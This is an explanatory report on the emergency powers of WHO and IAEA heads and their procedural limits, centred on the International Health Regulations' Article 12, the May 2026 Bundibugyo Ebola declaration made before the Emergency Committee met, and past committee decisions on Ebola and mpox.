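# Emergency powers of international agency heads and their procedural limits

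## Why an international agency gives emergency powers to one person

States create international agencies by treaty to do jobs that cross borders, such as tracking epidemics or checking that nuclear material stays out of weapons. Member states fund the agency, vote on its policy and appoint its head, who mostly runs an office and carries out what the members have agreed. In a few agencies, the head can also act in a crisis before the members have met. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency. The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seek an extra inspection in a state whose account of its nuclear material contains discrepancies. Neither official can force a government to do anything, but a single finding from either can reduce a country's trade or travel or damage its reputation, so the states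 that granted these powers also limited them. Anyone who wants an agency that could react within hours to an accident with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) faces the same tradeoff between speed and control.

### Who decides, and whom the head serves

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), which 61 states signed and which took effect in April 1948, sets out the usual structure. Every member state sends delegates to the World Health Assembly, which meets once a year to set policy, approve the budget and appoint the Director-General. A 34-person Executive Board handles business between sessions. The Assembly elects the countries that may each designate one Board member, for three years at a time. The Director-General and the staff make up the Secretariat, which does the daily work. Member states sit and vote in the Assembly and the Board, which are WHO's governing bodies.

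Although member states choose the head, the head may not work for any of them. Under Article 37 of the WHO Constitution, the Director-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and each member promises not to try to influence them. Article VII of the IAEA's founding treaty has nearly the same wording. These rules matter because governments would be reluctant to report an embarrassing outbreak early, or to let the agency's inspectors into their laboratories, if they thought its head worked for another government.

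An agency head is independent of individual governments but still answers to governments acting together through a governing body. WHO's Director-General is "subject to the authority of the Board" under Article 31, and the IAEA's works under the control of its own Board. A Board majority may well be allowed to give an order that would break the rules if it came from a single health minister.

In practice, the head is not fully insulated from political pressure. Gian Luca Burci, a senior fellow at the Geneva Graduate Institute, calls the choice of a WHO head "intrinsically political" in the Global Health Platform's *Enhancing the World Health Organization (WHO) Director-General 2027 Election Process*. Until reforms in 2012 and 2013, the Board sent the Assembly a single name, and the Assembly always confirmed it. The Board now nominates up to three people and the whole membership chooses among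 them by secret ballot, which makes it harder for a small group of states to control the result. A first-term head may still want those states' votes for a second term. States can also exert pressure through funding. The United States, historically WHO's largest donor, said that it had completed its withdrawal in January 2026, according to Health Policy Watch. Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline* that when the candidates for the next term met member states in Geneva that November, they agreed on the need for scientific independence but disagreed about how to fund the agency.

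### WHO and the IAEA

WHO is a specialized agency of the United Nations, and its Constitution sets it the aim of the highest possible level of health for all peoples. Article 28(i) lets the Executive Board take emergency measures and authorize the Director-General to fight an epidemic. Articles 21 and 22 let the Assembly adopt regulations against the international spread of disease, which bind every member that does not opt out within a set period. The Assembly used that power in 2005 to adopt the International Health Regulations (the Regulations), after the 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS had exposed gaps in older rules, and it last amended them in 2024. A state bound by the Regulations is called a State Party. The second term of the current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, ends on 15 August 2027 (WHO, 2026), and nobody may serve a third. Member states have proposed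 seven candidates to succeed him (WHO, 2026). The Board will draw up its shortlist at a session that opens on 25 January 2027, the Assembly will appoint one of the nominees in late May, and the new head will take office on 16 August.

Under its Statute, a treaty that opened for signature in October 1956, the IAEA promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and must ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. All members meet yearly in a General Conference, but a smaller Board of Governors holds most of the power. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state of any region that those ten leave out, and the General Conference elects 22 more, taking geography into account. The Board has 35 members and usually meets five times a year, according to an archived IAEA page, *Board of Governors*. It appoints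 the Director General for four years with the Conference's approval, whereas WHO's Board can only nominate one. Article XII of the Statute covers inspectors and what happens when they find a breach. In most countries, inspectors work under a safeguards agreement, a treaty under which the IAEA checks that a state does not divert its nuclear material to weapons.

The current IAEA head, Rafael Grossi, is also running for Secretary-General of the United Nations. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reported that he placed second in a November straw poll of the Security Council, with nine members encouraging him and four discouraging him. It also noted accusations of partisanship, mainly from Iran. Article VII has no clause on candidacies for other posts. Still, an official who asks governments for their votes while deciding what to report about some of them strains the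 principle behind the article, even if he does his job impeccably.

### Why not leave it to the members?

The simplest argument for giving one person emergency powers is that governing bodies meet infrequently. WHO's Assembly meets in May, so if a disease surfaced in June, the next regular session would be eleven months away. WHO's Executive Board has to meet only twice a year, and the IAEA Board usually has no meetings scheduled between November and March. The argument is limited, though, because governing bodies can meet early. The Executive Board or a majority of WHO's members can call a special session of the Assembly, and the IAEA Board can meet whenever it decides to.

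The more serious difficulty is how long states take to agree once they have met. In late 2026 the Security Council, which has only 15 members and sits all year, was trying to choose a new Secretary-General before the incumbent's term ended on 31 December. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported that, according to leaked results of the 30 November vote, the front-runner had eleven members in favor and two permanent members against. Four days later the Council still had no agreement, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Filling a post invites more bargaining than judging whether an outbreak is dangerous, so the episode probably exaggerates how slow states would be in an emergency. It does show that a government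 with a strong interest and a veto can hold up a large majority. The country where an outbreak began usually has such an interest, and even without a veto it can lobby and delay.

The International Health Regulations set deadlines in hours. Under the text as amended in 2024 (World Health Assembly, *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments*, 2024), a State Party has 24 hours after assessing a suspicious event to notify WHO. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks the government about it, the government has 24 hours to reply. If the Director-General thinks an emergency is under way and the affected state disagrees, they have 48 hours to reach a common view before the procedure continues without one. Dozens of delegates who each need instructions from their capitals would struggle to work that quickly.

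The agency head also often has information that member states lack. Much of the early information about an outbreak reaches WHO in confidence, and WHO generally may not share a government's own reports with other states until the Director-General has declared an emergency or one of a few other conditions is met, such as confirmed spread across borders. If the Assembly had to vote on the first alarm, most of its members would not have seen the data. Similarly, IAEA inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.

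Governments have answered these difficulties by negotiating the rules slowly, in calm periods, and having one official apply them quickly. At WHO, the 1946 Constitution left it to the Board to authorize emergency steps against an epidemic. The 2005 Regulations gave the first decision to the Director-General, who used that power in May 2026 to declare an Ebola emergency before his expert committee had met.

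The drawback of giving these powers to one person is discretion, meaning an official's freedom under a rule to choose whether, when and how to act. A head who raises the alarm too early can cause needless border closures and will find it harder to get states to act on the next one. One who waits too long lets the disease spread. Either mistake may be honest, but it may also come from pressure, because the head depends on the affected state for samples, data and entry, and so has strong reasons not to offend it. A committee of states would feel that pressure too, but no one can outvote a single official who gives way.

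### Four powers, none of them an order

Agencies hand out crisis powers in different combinations, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

The head may raise an alarm. At WHO, the Director-General does this by issuing a determination (commonly called a "declaration"), a formal legal finding that an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. Among other legal effects, the determination allows WHO to share information that a government gave it in confidence and requires the Director-General to issue advice.

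During a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the Director-General of the World Health Organization issues temporary recommendations, which the International Health Regulations define as non-binding and limited in time. These can range from no special measures to refusing entry to people who may carry the disease, with medical examinations and quarantine in between.

A head may also demand access to places, records and people. Under the Statute, IAEA inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that safeguards cover, as far as they need it to account for nuclear material. State officials may accompany the inspectors only if they do not slow them down. If the information a state has given is not enough, the Director General can seek a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine visits. WHO has no comparable power. It must offer to help a government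 assess an outbreak, but if the government declines, the most WHO can do in response is share what it knows with other states, and only when the size of the risk justifies it.

Finally, the head may refer a case to a stronger body. Under Article XII, the IAEA's Director General sends the inspectors' report of a breach to the Board of Governors. The Board then calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the matter to the UN Security Council. Only the Board can make that referral. The Director General's role ends with delivering the report, though its contents can matter a great deal.

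Neither agency can enforce any of this. A government can ignore a recommendation, leave WHO's offer unanswered or refuse to admit inspectors, and neither agency has a police force. The IAEA Board can cut off the agency's help and ask for its materials back, but this affects only states that receive them. The head mostly controls official information, which can still influence governments and courts. During COVID-19, governments cited WHO's declaration in their decrees and judges considered it when they reviewed restrictions, as Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) points out.

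### The kinds of limit

Because the head's power works through influence, the limits on it govern how the head reaches a finding and how long the finding lasts. Some of them apply before the head acts:

- Written criteria are tests, fixed in advance, that a situation must meet before the head may act, such as the definition of a PHEIC.
- A duty to consult obliges the head to hear the state concerned before deciding, which need not mean obtaining its consent.
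- Expert advice is the opinion of specialists whom the head must ask and whose answer the head must weigh. At WHO they form an Emergency Committee, which the Director-General selects for the particular emergency.

Others apply afterward, or can:

- An expiry clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it; WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months.
- Approval by states makes a measure depend on a vote in a governing body. The vote can come first, or the rules can let the head act at once and end the measure unless the governing body approves it in time, an arrangement best called confirmation after the act.
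- Later review is an examination, when the rush is over, of how the head used the power and whether the rules worked.

Consultation and expert advice take up scarce time in an emergency, but they can stop a mistake before anyone acts on it. Expiry and confirmation don't delay the initial decision, but by the time they end a bad measure, governments may already have closed their borders because of it. WHO's rules rely mainly on criteria, consultation, experts and expiry, and no governing body votes on whether an emergency exists. At the IAEA, states must vote before nearly anything can follow from the head's report. At its May 2027 session, the World Health Assembly must review how the amended Regulations are working and appoint the next Director-General, who will use them.

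## How the WHO Director-General declares a health emergency

Article 12 of the International Health Regulations gives the Director-General the power to declare an emergency and sets out the steps for doing so. Its current wording comes from amendments the World Health Assembly adopted in 2024. *To tier or not to tier* calls the determination of an emergency the "cornerstone" of the Regulations and says people still argue over whether it is fundamentally a technical or a political judgment. Most of the steps are clear, but it is less clear when the Emergency Committee must give its advice, which became a practical question in May 2026.

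### How word of an outbreak reaches WHO

Normally the government of the affected country has to come forward. Its officials assess the event with the decision instrument, a questionnaire in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases skip the questionnaire: a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype obliges the government to notify WHO. For any other event, officials answer four questions:

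- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO within 24 hours if it answers yes to two or more questions on the questionnaire. This threshold is low. Requests for information from foreign officials or international media count as a yes to the question about travel or trade restrictions, so press attention alone can produce one of the two. A government that lacks the data to finish the questionnaire should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

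Under Article 9, WHO can use reports from sources other than the government concerned. Other states must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveler or a contaminated shipment. Before WHO acts on such a report, it must consult the government concerned and try to verify the report. It may keep its source confidential only where it can justify doing so, so a doctor in a country that punishes leaks might reasonably hesitate to contact WHO.

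### What counts as an emergency

After receiving the information, the Director-General must decide whether the event meets all three parts of the PHEIC definition in Article 1: it is extraordinary, it puts other states at risk through the spread of disease, and it potentially requires a coordinated response.

The Director-General can declare an emergency before a disease crosses a border, because the Regulations define a public health risk as a likelihood. Eccleston-Turner (2020), in *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, also argues that a risk of spread is enough. The wording of the Regulations supports this argument on its own, but his example is shaky. He says WHO declared the 2014 polio emergency without any cross-border transmission, whereas *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* attributes that declaration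 to the international spread of the wild virus.

No article defines "extraordinary", and "potentially" excludes very little, but Eccleston-Turner argues that the Director-General still has very little choice. He treats the definition as a legal test, so the Director-General must declare an emergency if an event meets it, and may not consider whether the timing is convenient. WHO officials have not always agreed. *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) cites leaked emails from the West African Ebola epidemic in which senior staff, worried about damaging relations with the affected countries, called a declaration "a last resort" that "could be seen as a hostile act".

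The strict reading seems right about diplomacy, because nothing in Article 12 makes good relations a reason not to declare an emergency. It is less convincing about economic effects. The Director-General must also assess "the risk of interference with international traffic", which is not part of the definition of a PHEIC, and the Regulations do not specify whether that risk should count for or against a declaration. If governments look likely to close their borders, the Director-General could declare early to advise against it, or could hold off for fear of prompting the closures.

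### Agreement, or 48 hours

A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way has made only a "preliminary determination" and must then consult every state where the event "is occurring". Before the 2024 amendments, the wording referred to the state where the event "arises", which arguably left out countries that had only imported cases.

If the state agrees, Article 12(2) applies. The Director-General seeks the Emergency Committee's views on "appropriate temporary recommendations".

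If the Director-General and the state where the event is occurring do not agree within 48 hours on whether it is an emergency, Article 12(3) requires the question to be decided under the procedure in Article 49. The Director-General convenes the Emergency Committee, by video call or email if necessary, and gives it the available information and any proposed recommendations. The state may present its case to the Committee but may not ask for a postponement. The Committee elects a chair, deliberates and sends its views to the Director-General, who makes the final decision. The Director-General then sends all States Parties the decision, the Committee's views and the names of its members.

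A government that opposes an emergency declaration is heard and can delay the decision somewhat, but it cannot veto it. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal point out that Article 12(3) lets WHO declare an emergency in a state's territory against that state's express wishes. When an outbreak spans several countries, one government's objection would apparently be enough to prevent consensus and bring in the Committee.

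A government's objection could delay the process by about four days if the Director-General convenes the Emergency Committee only after the 48 hours that Article 12 allows for talks with the government. This estimate assumes the committee would meet as quickly as in 2009, when WHO's first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to the *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Nothing in Article 12 stops the Director-General from convening the committee during the talks, which could cut the delay to about two days. The article is vague about when the 48 hours begin.

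### Must the Committee speak first?

Article 12(4) lists five matters that the Director-General must consider in determining whether an event is a PHEIC:

- information from the affected state or states;
- the decision instrument in Annex 2;
- the advice of the Emergency Committee;
- scientific principles, the available scientific evidence and other relevant information;
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

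Because this list includes the Committee's advice, the list taken alone would require the Committee to meet before any declaration. Yet Article 12(2) seems to let the Director-General agree with the affected state that an emergency exists, then consult the Committee only on recommendations. Lawyers can reasonably argue for either reading.

The first argument for waiting for the Committee is that the list in Article 12(4) covers every determination, with no exception for a state that agrees. The drafters could have made an exception for urgency, as they did in Article 17, which allows "urgent circumstances" to limit the attention the Director-General gives to two of the items he or she must weigh before issuing recommendations. The word "preliminary" also supports waiting, since the state is consulted only on a preliminary determination, while the "final determination" appears in Article 49,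 after the Committee has given its views. Article 48 lists whether an event is a PHEIC first among the Committee's tasks, and Eccleston-Turner calls the Committee "central" to the process. Until 2026, every Director-General who declared an emergency had convened the Committee first. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* describes the Committee's recommendation as a precondition, but this overstates its role, because the Committee only advises and the Director-General may decide otherwise.

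The argument that the Director-General may declare an emergency before consulting the Emergency Committee rests mainly on the difference between two paragraphs of Article 12. Article 12(3) sends the determination itself through the Committee when the state objects, while Article 12(2) sends only the recommendations when the state agrees. If the Committee had to rule on the emergency in both cases, the different wording would be hard to explain. Article 12(3) would still have a purpose, since it limits negotiations with the state to 48 hours, but that does not explain why Article 12(2) mentions only recommendations.

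The rule on ending an emergency also supports the view that the Director-General can declare one without first seeking the Emergency Committee's advice if the state concerned agrees. Article 12(5) requires the Article 49 procedure for ending an emergency whether or not the state agrees, and the drafters could have required the same for declaring one. The Committee also gives its views only "at the request of the Director-General", so the duty to consider its advice may cover only whatever advice exists at the time.

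The reading that the Director-General can declare an emergency before convening the Emergency Committee existed long before anyone acted on it. The *World Health Organization Perspective*, written when the 2009 influenza pandemic was still the only declared emergency, lists convening a Committee among the outcomes of a determination. In *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, the Director-General likewise makes an assessment, consults the affected states and "subsequently" seeks the Committee's views. In 2009, however, the Committee met before the declaration.

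The wording slightly favors acting first when the state agrees. A court is unlikely to settle the question. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal explain that only states can be parties to contested cases at the International Court of Justice, that its advisory opinions can interpret the law but not enforce it, and that immunity has blocked every attempt to sue an international organization in national courts. The actions Directors-General take, and whether states tolerate them, will probably decide the question.

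### The Ebola determination of May 2026

An outbreak of Bundibugyo, a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, tested this process. *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu* (Liu, 2026) identifies the first known patient as a nurse in Bunia, in the Ituri province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and dates the case to 24 April. Field tests could detect only the more common Zaire species, so samples had to travel more than 1,000 miles to the capital, Kinshasa, and some arrived at the wrong temperature. Laboratory confirmation came 20 days after the first death.

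Early on Sunday 17 May, Tedros declared a PHEIC based on his talks with the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, without consulting a committee of experts. WHO's formal statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), cites Article 12(2) and gives his reasons under each part of the PHEIC definition.

The Director-General called the event extraordinary because of both the known cases and the signs of undetected ones. As of 16 May, Ituri had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths across at least three health zones. At least four health workers had died in circumstances suggesting a viral hemorrhagic fever. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than detected. Fighting, a mobile population and a large network of informal clinics made further spread likely, and there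 was no approved drug or vaccine.

The risk to other states was easier to establish. Uganda had confirmed two cases in Kampala, on 15 and 16 May, in people who had traveled from the DRC and had no apparent link to each other. One of them had died. Tedros judged that countries sharing a land border with the DRC were at high risk.

The Director-General explained the need for a coordinated response, the remaining criterion, in a single sentence about establishing the extent of the outbreak, coordinating surveillance and scaling up operations. That was probably enough, since the definition requires only a potential need. He also found that the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm.

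The statement lists the information from the two governments, the scientific evidence and the three risk assessments among the matters that Tedros had considered. It does not mention the Committee's advice, which did not exist yet, or Annex 2. Leaving out Annex 2 is odd but harmless, because the facts in the statement easily support answering yes to two of the annex's questions. Deaths among health workers count toward a serious impact, and infected travelers in Kampala show international spread. The phrase "inter alia" also leaves room for matters that the statement does not name.

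The haste led to one visible mistake. The original version included a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, in someone who had returned from Ituri. A confirmatory test came back negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The finding did not depend on that case, but a similar error could have mattered a great deal if there had been less evidence.

### From "WHO advice" to formal recommendations

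Because Tedros acted under Article 12(2), he could not issue temporary recommendations immediately. Article 15 requires him to issue them after a determination, but only through the Article 49 procedure, which means hearing the Committee first. In the meantime, he issued a list headed "WHO advice", which he promised to refine once the experts had met. Article 14 allows WHO to give such advice at any time.

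The Committee met on 19 May. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the Committee's advice "aligned" with the determination that the event was a public health emergency of international concern but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros issued the temporary recommendations on 22 May, five days after the declaration.

The two lists largely overlap. Both recommend isolating patients, tracing their contacts, screening departing travelers and burying the dead safely. The later one is more detailed. It sorts countries by risk, from "very high" for the DRC to "low" for states far from the outbreak, and includes a warning that a widely used testing platform cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus. It also has states report daily on cases in the two affected countries and quarterly on how every country is carrying out the recommendations. Its advice against border restrictions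 is weaker. The advice of 17 May was that "no country should close its borders", because such measures had "no basis in science". The advice of 22 May was only that WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time" of issue. Some governments still restricted travel.

The Committee also gave a view on whether there was an emergency, which is more than Article 12(2) strictly requires. This partly meets the Director-General's duty to consider its advice, though two days late. It is unclear how free the experts were to disagree. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, a report for Health Policy Watch, quotes the chair, Lucille Blumberg, as saying that "our prime aim was to support the decision", and to decide whether the event was a PHEIC. These two aims are awkward to combine. She may have been speaking loosely, and the evidence was strong enough that an independent panel would very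 likely have agreed. Still, it is harder to tell the Director-General that he was wrong to declare an emergency on Sunday, with governments watching, than to advise him against it beforehand.

### Praise for the speed, and complaints of lateness

Tedros had to explain his decision quickly because the World Health Assembly was meeting in Geneva that same week. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reports that he told delegates he had acted under Article 12, after consulting both ministers, because he was concerned about "the scale and speed of the epidemic". He also said he had not taken the step lightly, according to Native News Online. At a briefing on 20 May, he updated the figures to 51 confirmed cases in the DRC and almost 600 suspected ones (WHO, 2026). Wider testing explains some of the increase, but the figures are consistent with his earlier warning that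 the outbreak was much larger than the first counts showed.

Liu, a doctor who has worked in Ebola treatment centers and sits on the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, called the decision not to wait for the Committee "real progress". Reza Khabook, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, praised the decision as swift and grounded in procedure, and argued that a declaration under Article 12 is "not a unilateral act", since the Director-General must first consult the affected state. That describes the procedure fairly but overstates how strong a check consultation is. The governments of the DRC and Uganda could represent their own interests, but not those of the airlines, traders and neighboring countries that a declaration also affects. Those groups had no one to test the evidence on their behalf until the Committee met.

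US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose government had already left WHO, said that the agency had been "a little late to identify this thing", as Anderson reports. Tedros said this might reflect a "lack of understanding" of the Regulations, under which WHO supports a country's surveillance and does not replace it. He also blamed the fighting in Ituri, which had driven out health workers and other people. Rubio was right that the virus had been spreading long before it was identified. Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO declaring the outbreak of Ebola Disease*, took the number of suspected cases before confirmation as a sign that the virus had already been spreading. But Rubio's complaint is about detection, and no rule about the Committee would have made that faster.

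By contrast, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, consulted its expert group before declaring a continental emergency. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from a secretariat that works on pandemic preparedness, describes that consultation as still under way when WHO had already declared its own emergency. *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a comment in *The Lancet*, reports that Africa CDC had made its declaration by early June.

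Skipping a step gained Tedros about two days, judging by when the Committee met. He did not need the declaration to share the two governments' reports with other states, because confirmed international spread already allowed that, but it did get the attention of governments and donors sooner. Liu was blunt about the limits of a faster alarm: "The house is still burning." Two days also seem modest compared with the twenty days that the virus went unidentified.

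By 3 June, the DRC had 344 confirmed cases and Uganda had 15, according to the *Lancet* comment. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that in August the Committee found the epidemic's growth in the DRC to be "of grave concern", while Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. By the third meeting, on 17 November, the epidemic had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces, according to WHO (2026). These figures leave little doubt that the event was extraordinary, but they are much weaker evidence about the value of declaring early. The declaration alerted both countries on the same Sunday, and only Uganda, which began with two known cases and no war in the affected area, stopped the virus.

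## The expert committee and how much its advice binds

Tedros could declare the Ebola emergency of May 2026 before any experts had met because the Emergency Committee's opinion is only advice. Even so, from 2009 until the summer of 2022, every Director-General who declared a health emergency did so with the Committee's support. The Regulations do not require this deference, and they let the Director-General control nearly everything about the Committee, including who sits on it.

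### Who picks the experts

Under Article 47, the Director-General appoints a roster of experts in all relevant fields. Each State Party may name one person to it, and intergovernmental organizations may propose others. When an event looks serious enough, the Director-General selects a committee from the roster or WHO's other expert panels, considering the expertise needed and fair geographical spread. The members should include at least one expert nominated by a state where the event is occurring, so an affected government can have a nominee on the committee in addition to its right to present its case. Neither the Assembly nor the Executive Board confirms the selection.

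The Director-General also decides when the Committee meets, sets its agenda and supplies its information, including a draft of any recommendations. The members elect their own chair but cannot call a meeting. Specialists can raise concerns about an outbreak in the press, but the Committee will not meet about it unless the Director-General agrees.

In *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation from WHO's secretariat, Dolea reports that staff now consider whether to convene a committee as part of every rapid risk assessment. That makes an outbreak harder to overlook, though the staff making these assessments work for the Director-General. Up to mid-2023, Directors-General had convened committees for ten events and declared seven of them emergencies. The other three were the respiratory disease MERS, yellow fever in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in the west of the DRC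 in May 2018.

Membership changes a great deal from one event to the next. According to the lists in Dolea's slides, four of the 18 members of the COVID-19 committee also sat on the 11-member polio committee, and none of the 16 members of the 2022 mpox committee sat on either. This makes sense, since a virologist who knows polio may know little about mpox. But it leaves few members who remember how an earlier committee interpreted the same legal definition.

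### Conflicts of interest and what WHO publishes

The rules on conflicts of interest come from WHO's general regulations for expert panels, which WHO already applied to Emergency Committees before the World Health Assembly wrote that practice into Article 48 in 2024. Staff check for conflicts before each meeting. When fifteen members and ten advisers met on mpox on 21 July 2022, an ethics officer reminded everyone to disclose any personal, professional, financial, intellectual or commercial interest, and WHO surveyed each person present and found no conflicts (WHO, 2022). Some of these specialists had studied the disease for years and very likely had an intellectual interest in it, so WHO presumably applies the term narrowly. Outsiders cannot check, because the report includes only the result.

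WHO withheld the names of the experts who advised it on the 2009 influenza pandemic until that emergency was over, but it now posts each committee's membership online. The 2024 amendments added a duty to send states the members' names along with their views.

The statements have also grown longer. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, counted 217 words in the first one, from 2009. Statements before COVID-19 averaged 1,020 words, and those since have averaged 2,992. The Committee is legally required only to prepare "a brief summary report" after each meeting.

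The Regulations set stricter procedures for the Review Committee, a separate panel that advises on how the Regulations are working and on long-term recommendations. The Director-General picks its members too, but has less control over what they produce. Members decide by majority vote and may attach a dissent with reasons, and nobody may change the text without the committee's consent. Governments may send representatives, who can speak if the chair agrees but cannot vote. The Director-General must pass the report on to the Assembly or the Executive Board. WHO's general regulations on expert panels apply to both bodies, but the rules on voting and dissent differ. ASIL (2024), a briefing from the American Society of International Law, describes the two as subject to the same rules.

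Speed explains part of the difference, since an Emergency Committee may have only one afternoon, but it doesn't explain why only Review Committee members have a right to publish a dissent. The Review Committee that examined the response to COVID-19 recommended that WHO stop expecting Emergency Committees to reach consensus and that their reports record any division. It also wanted States Parties to receive the documents the experts see. Dolea reports that Emergency Committee reports now include divergent views, without saying who held them.

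### Three refusals over Ebola

The longest dispute about the Committee's advice concerned an Ebola outbreak in the east of the DRC, where armed groups attacked health teams and many residents distrusted them. The outbreak was declared on 1 August 2018. Tedros convened the Committee that October, and he accepted its advice not to declare a PHEIC. The same day, the health lawyer Lawrence Gostin, faculty director of Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, said that the Committee should have recommended a declaration because the risk of spread was so high (O'Neill Institute, 2018). The Committee advised against a declaration again in April 2019. By late May the outbreak had passed 1,800 cases, and a WHO epidemiologist had died in an attack on a hospital in Butembo.

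In an interview for *Questions arise again over need to declare Ebola public health emergency* (Ravelo, 2019), Jaouad Mahjour, a WHO assistant director-general, said that the Committee had relied on a "strong analysis" and that little had changed since April. He also warned that states "overreact" to declarations, saying that in 2014 some had closed their borders and some flights had stopped.

*Provoking Barriers*, an article on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, reports that close to 25% of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice, both in that outbreak and in the 2009 pandemic. It argues that a declaration may make matters worse as long as governments face no penalty for ignoring WHO. The percentages do not show whether it does, because governments in 2014 were also afraid of Ebola itself and some would have closed their borders anyway.

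In June 2019 the virus reached Uganda. At its third meeting, the Committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary, that the Ugandan cases were international spread and that the risk to the region was very high. It still advised against a declaration because it judged that formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response. In a statement carried by Newswise (2019), the global health lawyer Alexandra Phelan called the way the Committee reached this conclusion "surprising".

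Whether the Committee went beyond the legal criteria depends on the third part of the PHEIC definition, that the event "potentially" requires a coordinated international response, since the members had in effect conceded the first two. In their defense, WHO had already placed the outbreak at the highest level of its internal emergency scale. A coordinated response was under way, and one could argue that the outbreak required nothing more.

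But the definition depends on whether an event may need coordination, and the Committee considered whether a declaration would add any. On its reading, the better WHO responded to an outbreak, the less the outbreak would count as an emergency. The definition also doesn't include worry about border closures. Gostin (2019), in *Long past time*, wrote that the outbreak had met the criteria "for many months", since the law requires only a high risk of international spread, and that WHO had held back because it feared travel restrictions. He seems to be right about the law.

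KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation* summarizes an article in *The Lancet* in which Johan Giesecke, writing for WHO's own advisory group on infectious hazards, instead defended the refusal and correctly noted that the decision lay with the Director-General. But Tedros had followed the Committee's recommendation each time, so neither he nor the experts had to answer for the refusals alone.

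The Committee changed its advice at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2019, after the first confirmed case in Goma, a city of almost two million people on the Rwandan border. It now found that the outbreak required a coordinated international response. PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a Public* (2019), from WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that members were also disappointed by funding delays and discussed the harm a declaration might do. Tedros declared the emergency that day and said it was "time for the world to take notice".

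The spread to Goma raised the risk to Rwanda, but the virus had already crossed one border in June. Money and attention are good reasons to want a declaration, but the definition of an emergency does not mention them. The Committee probably reached the right answer in July, though its reasoning was about as loose as it had been in June.

### What researchers found in the statements

Researchers who have read many of the committees' statements describe this looseness as normal. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) examined 66 statements, from the 2009 pandemic to the early days of COVID-19, to see which criteria the committees used and how they explained them. Many statements did not explain which criteria the event had met. Gostin co-wrote the study, so it is not entirely independent of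 the dispute over Ebola.

Hemmat and colleagues came to the same conclusion from a larger sample of 101 statements by ten committees between April 2009 and November 2023. They note that the MERS committee gave the lack of established human-to-human transmission as a reason not to recommend a declaration, while the Zika committee of 2016 gave gaps in knowledge as a reason to recommend one. The 2009 influenza committee did not use the word "extraordinary" when it supported a declaration, but it later justified ending the emergency because the event was no longer extraordinary.

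One of the three authors did the coding by hand, using only published text. Committee members may have argued about every criterion and left most of the argument out of a short summary. Some variation is also reasonable, because a new virus and a familiar one raise different doubts. Even so, a health ministry trying to predict whether its outbreak will count as an emergency would learn little from the earlier cases.

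Committee statements grew longer before their reasons improved. The COVID-19 committee's fourteenth meeting supported keeping the emergency in place partly to "maintain global attention", and its statements did not note all three criteria until the May 2023 meeting that ended the emergency. Hemmat and colleagues credit the 2022 mpox committee with the first clear discussion of all three, though its members could not agree on whether they were met.

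### Mpox: nine against, six in favor

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash and that WHO still called monkeypox in 2022, had long circulated in parts of Africa. That spring it began to spread in dozens of countries that had not had it before, mostly among men who have sex with men. Tedros convened a committee on 23 June, when WHO had reports of 3,040 cases from 47 countries. The members noted that few patients had needed hospital care. Eleven thought the outbreak was not a PHEIC and three thought it was, but the committee reached a consensus against declaring one, and Tedros accepted its advice.

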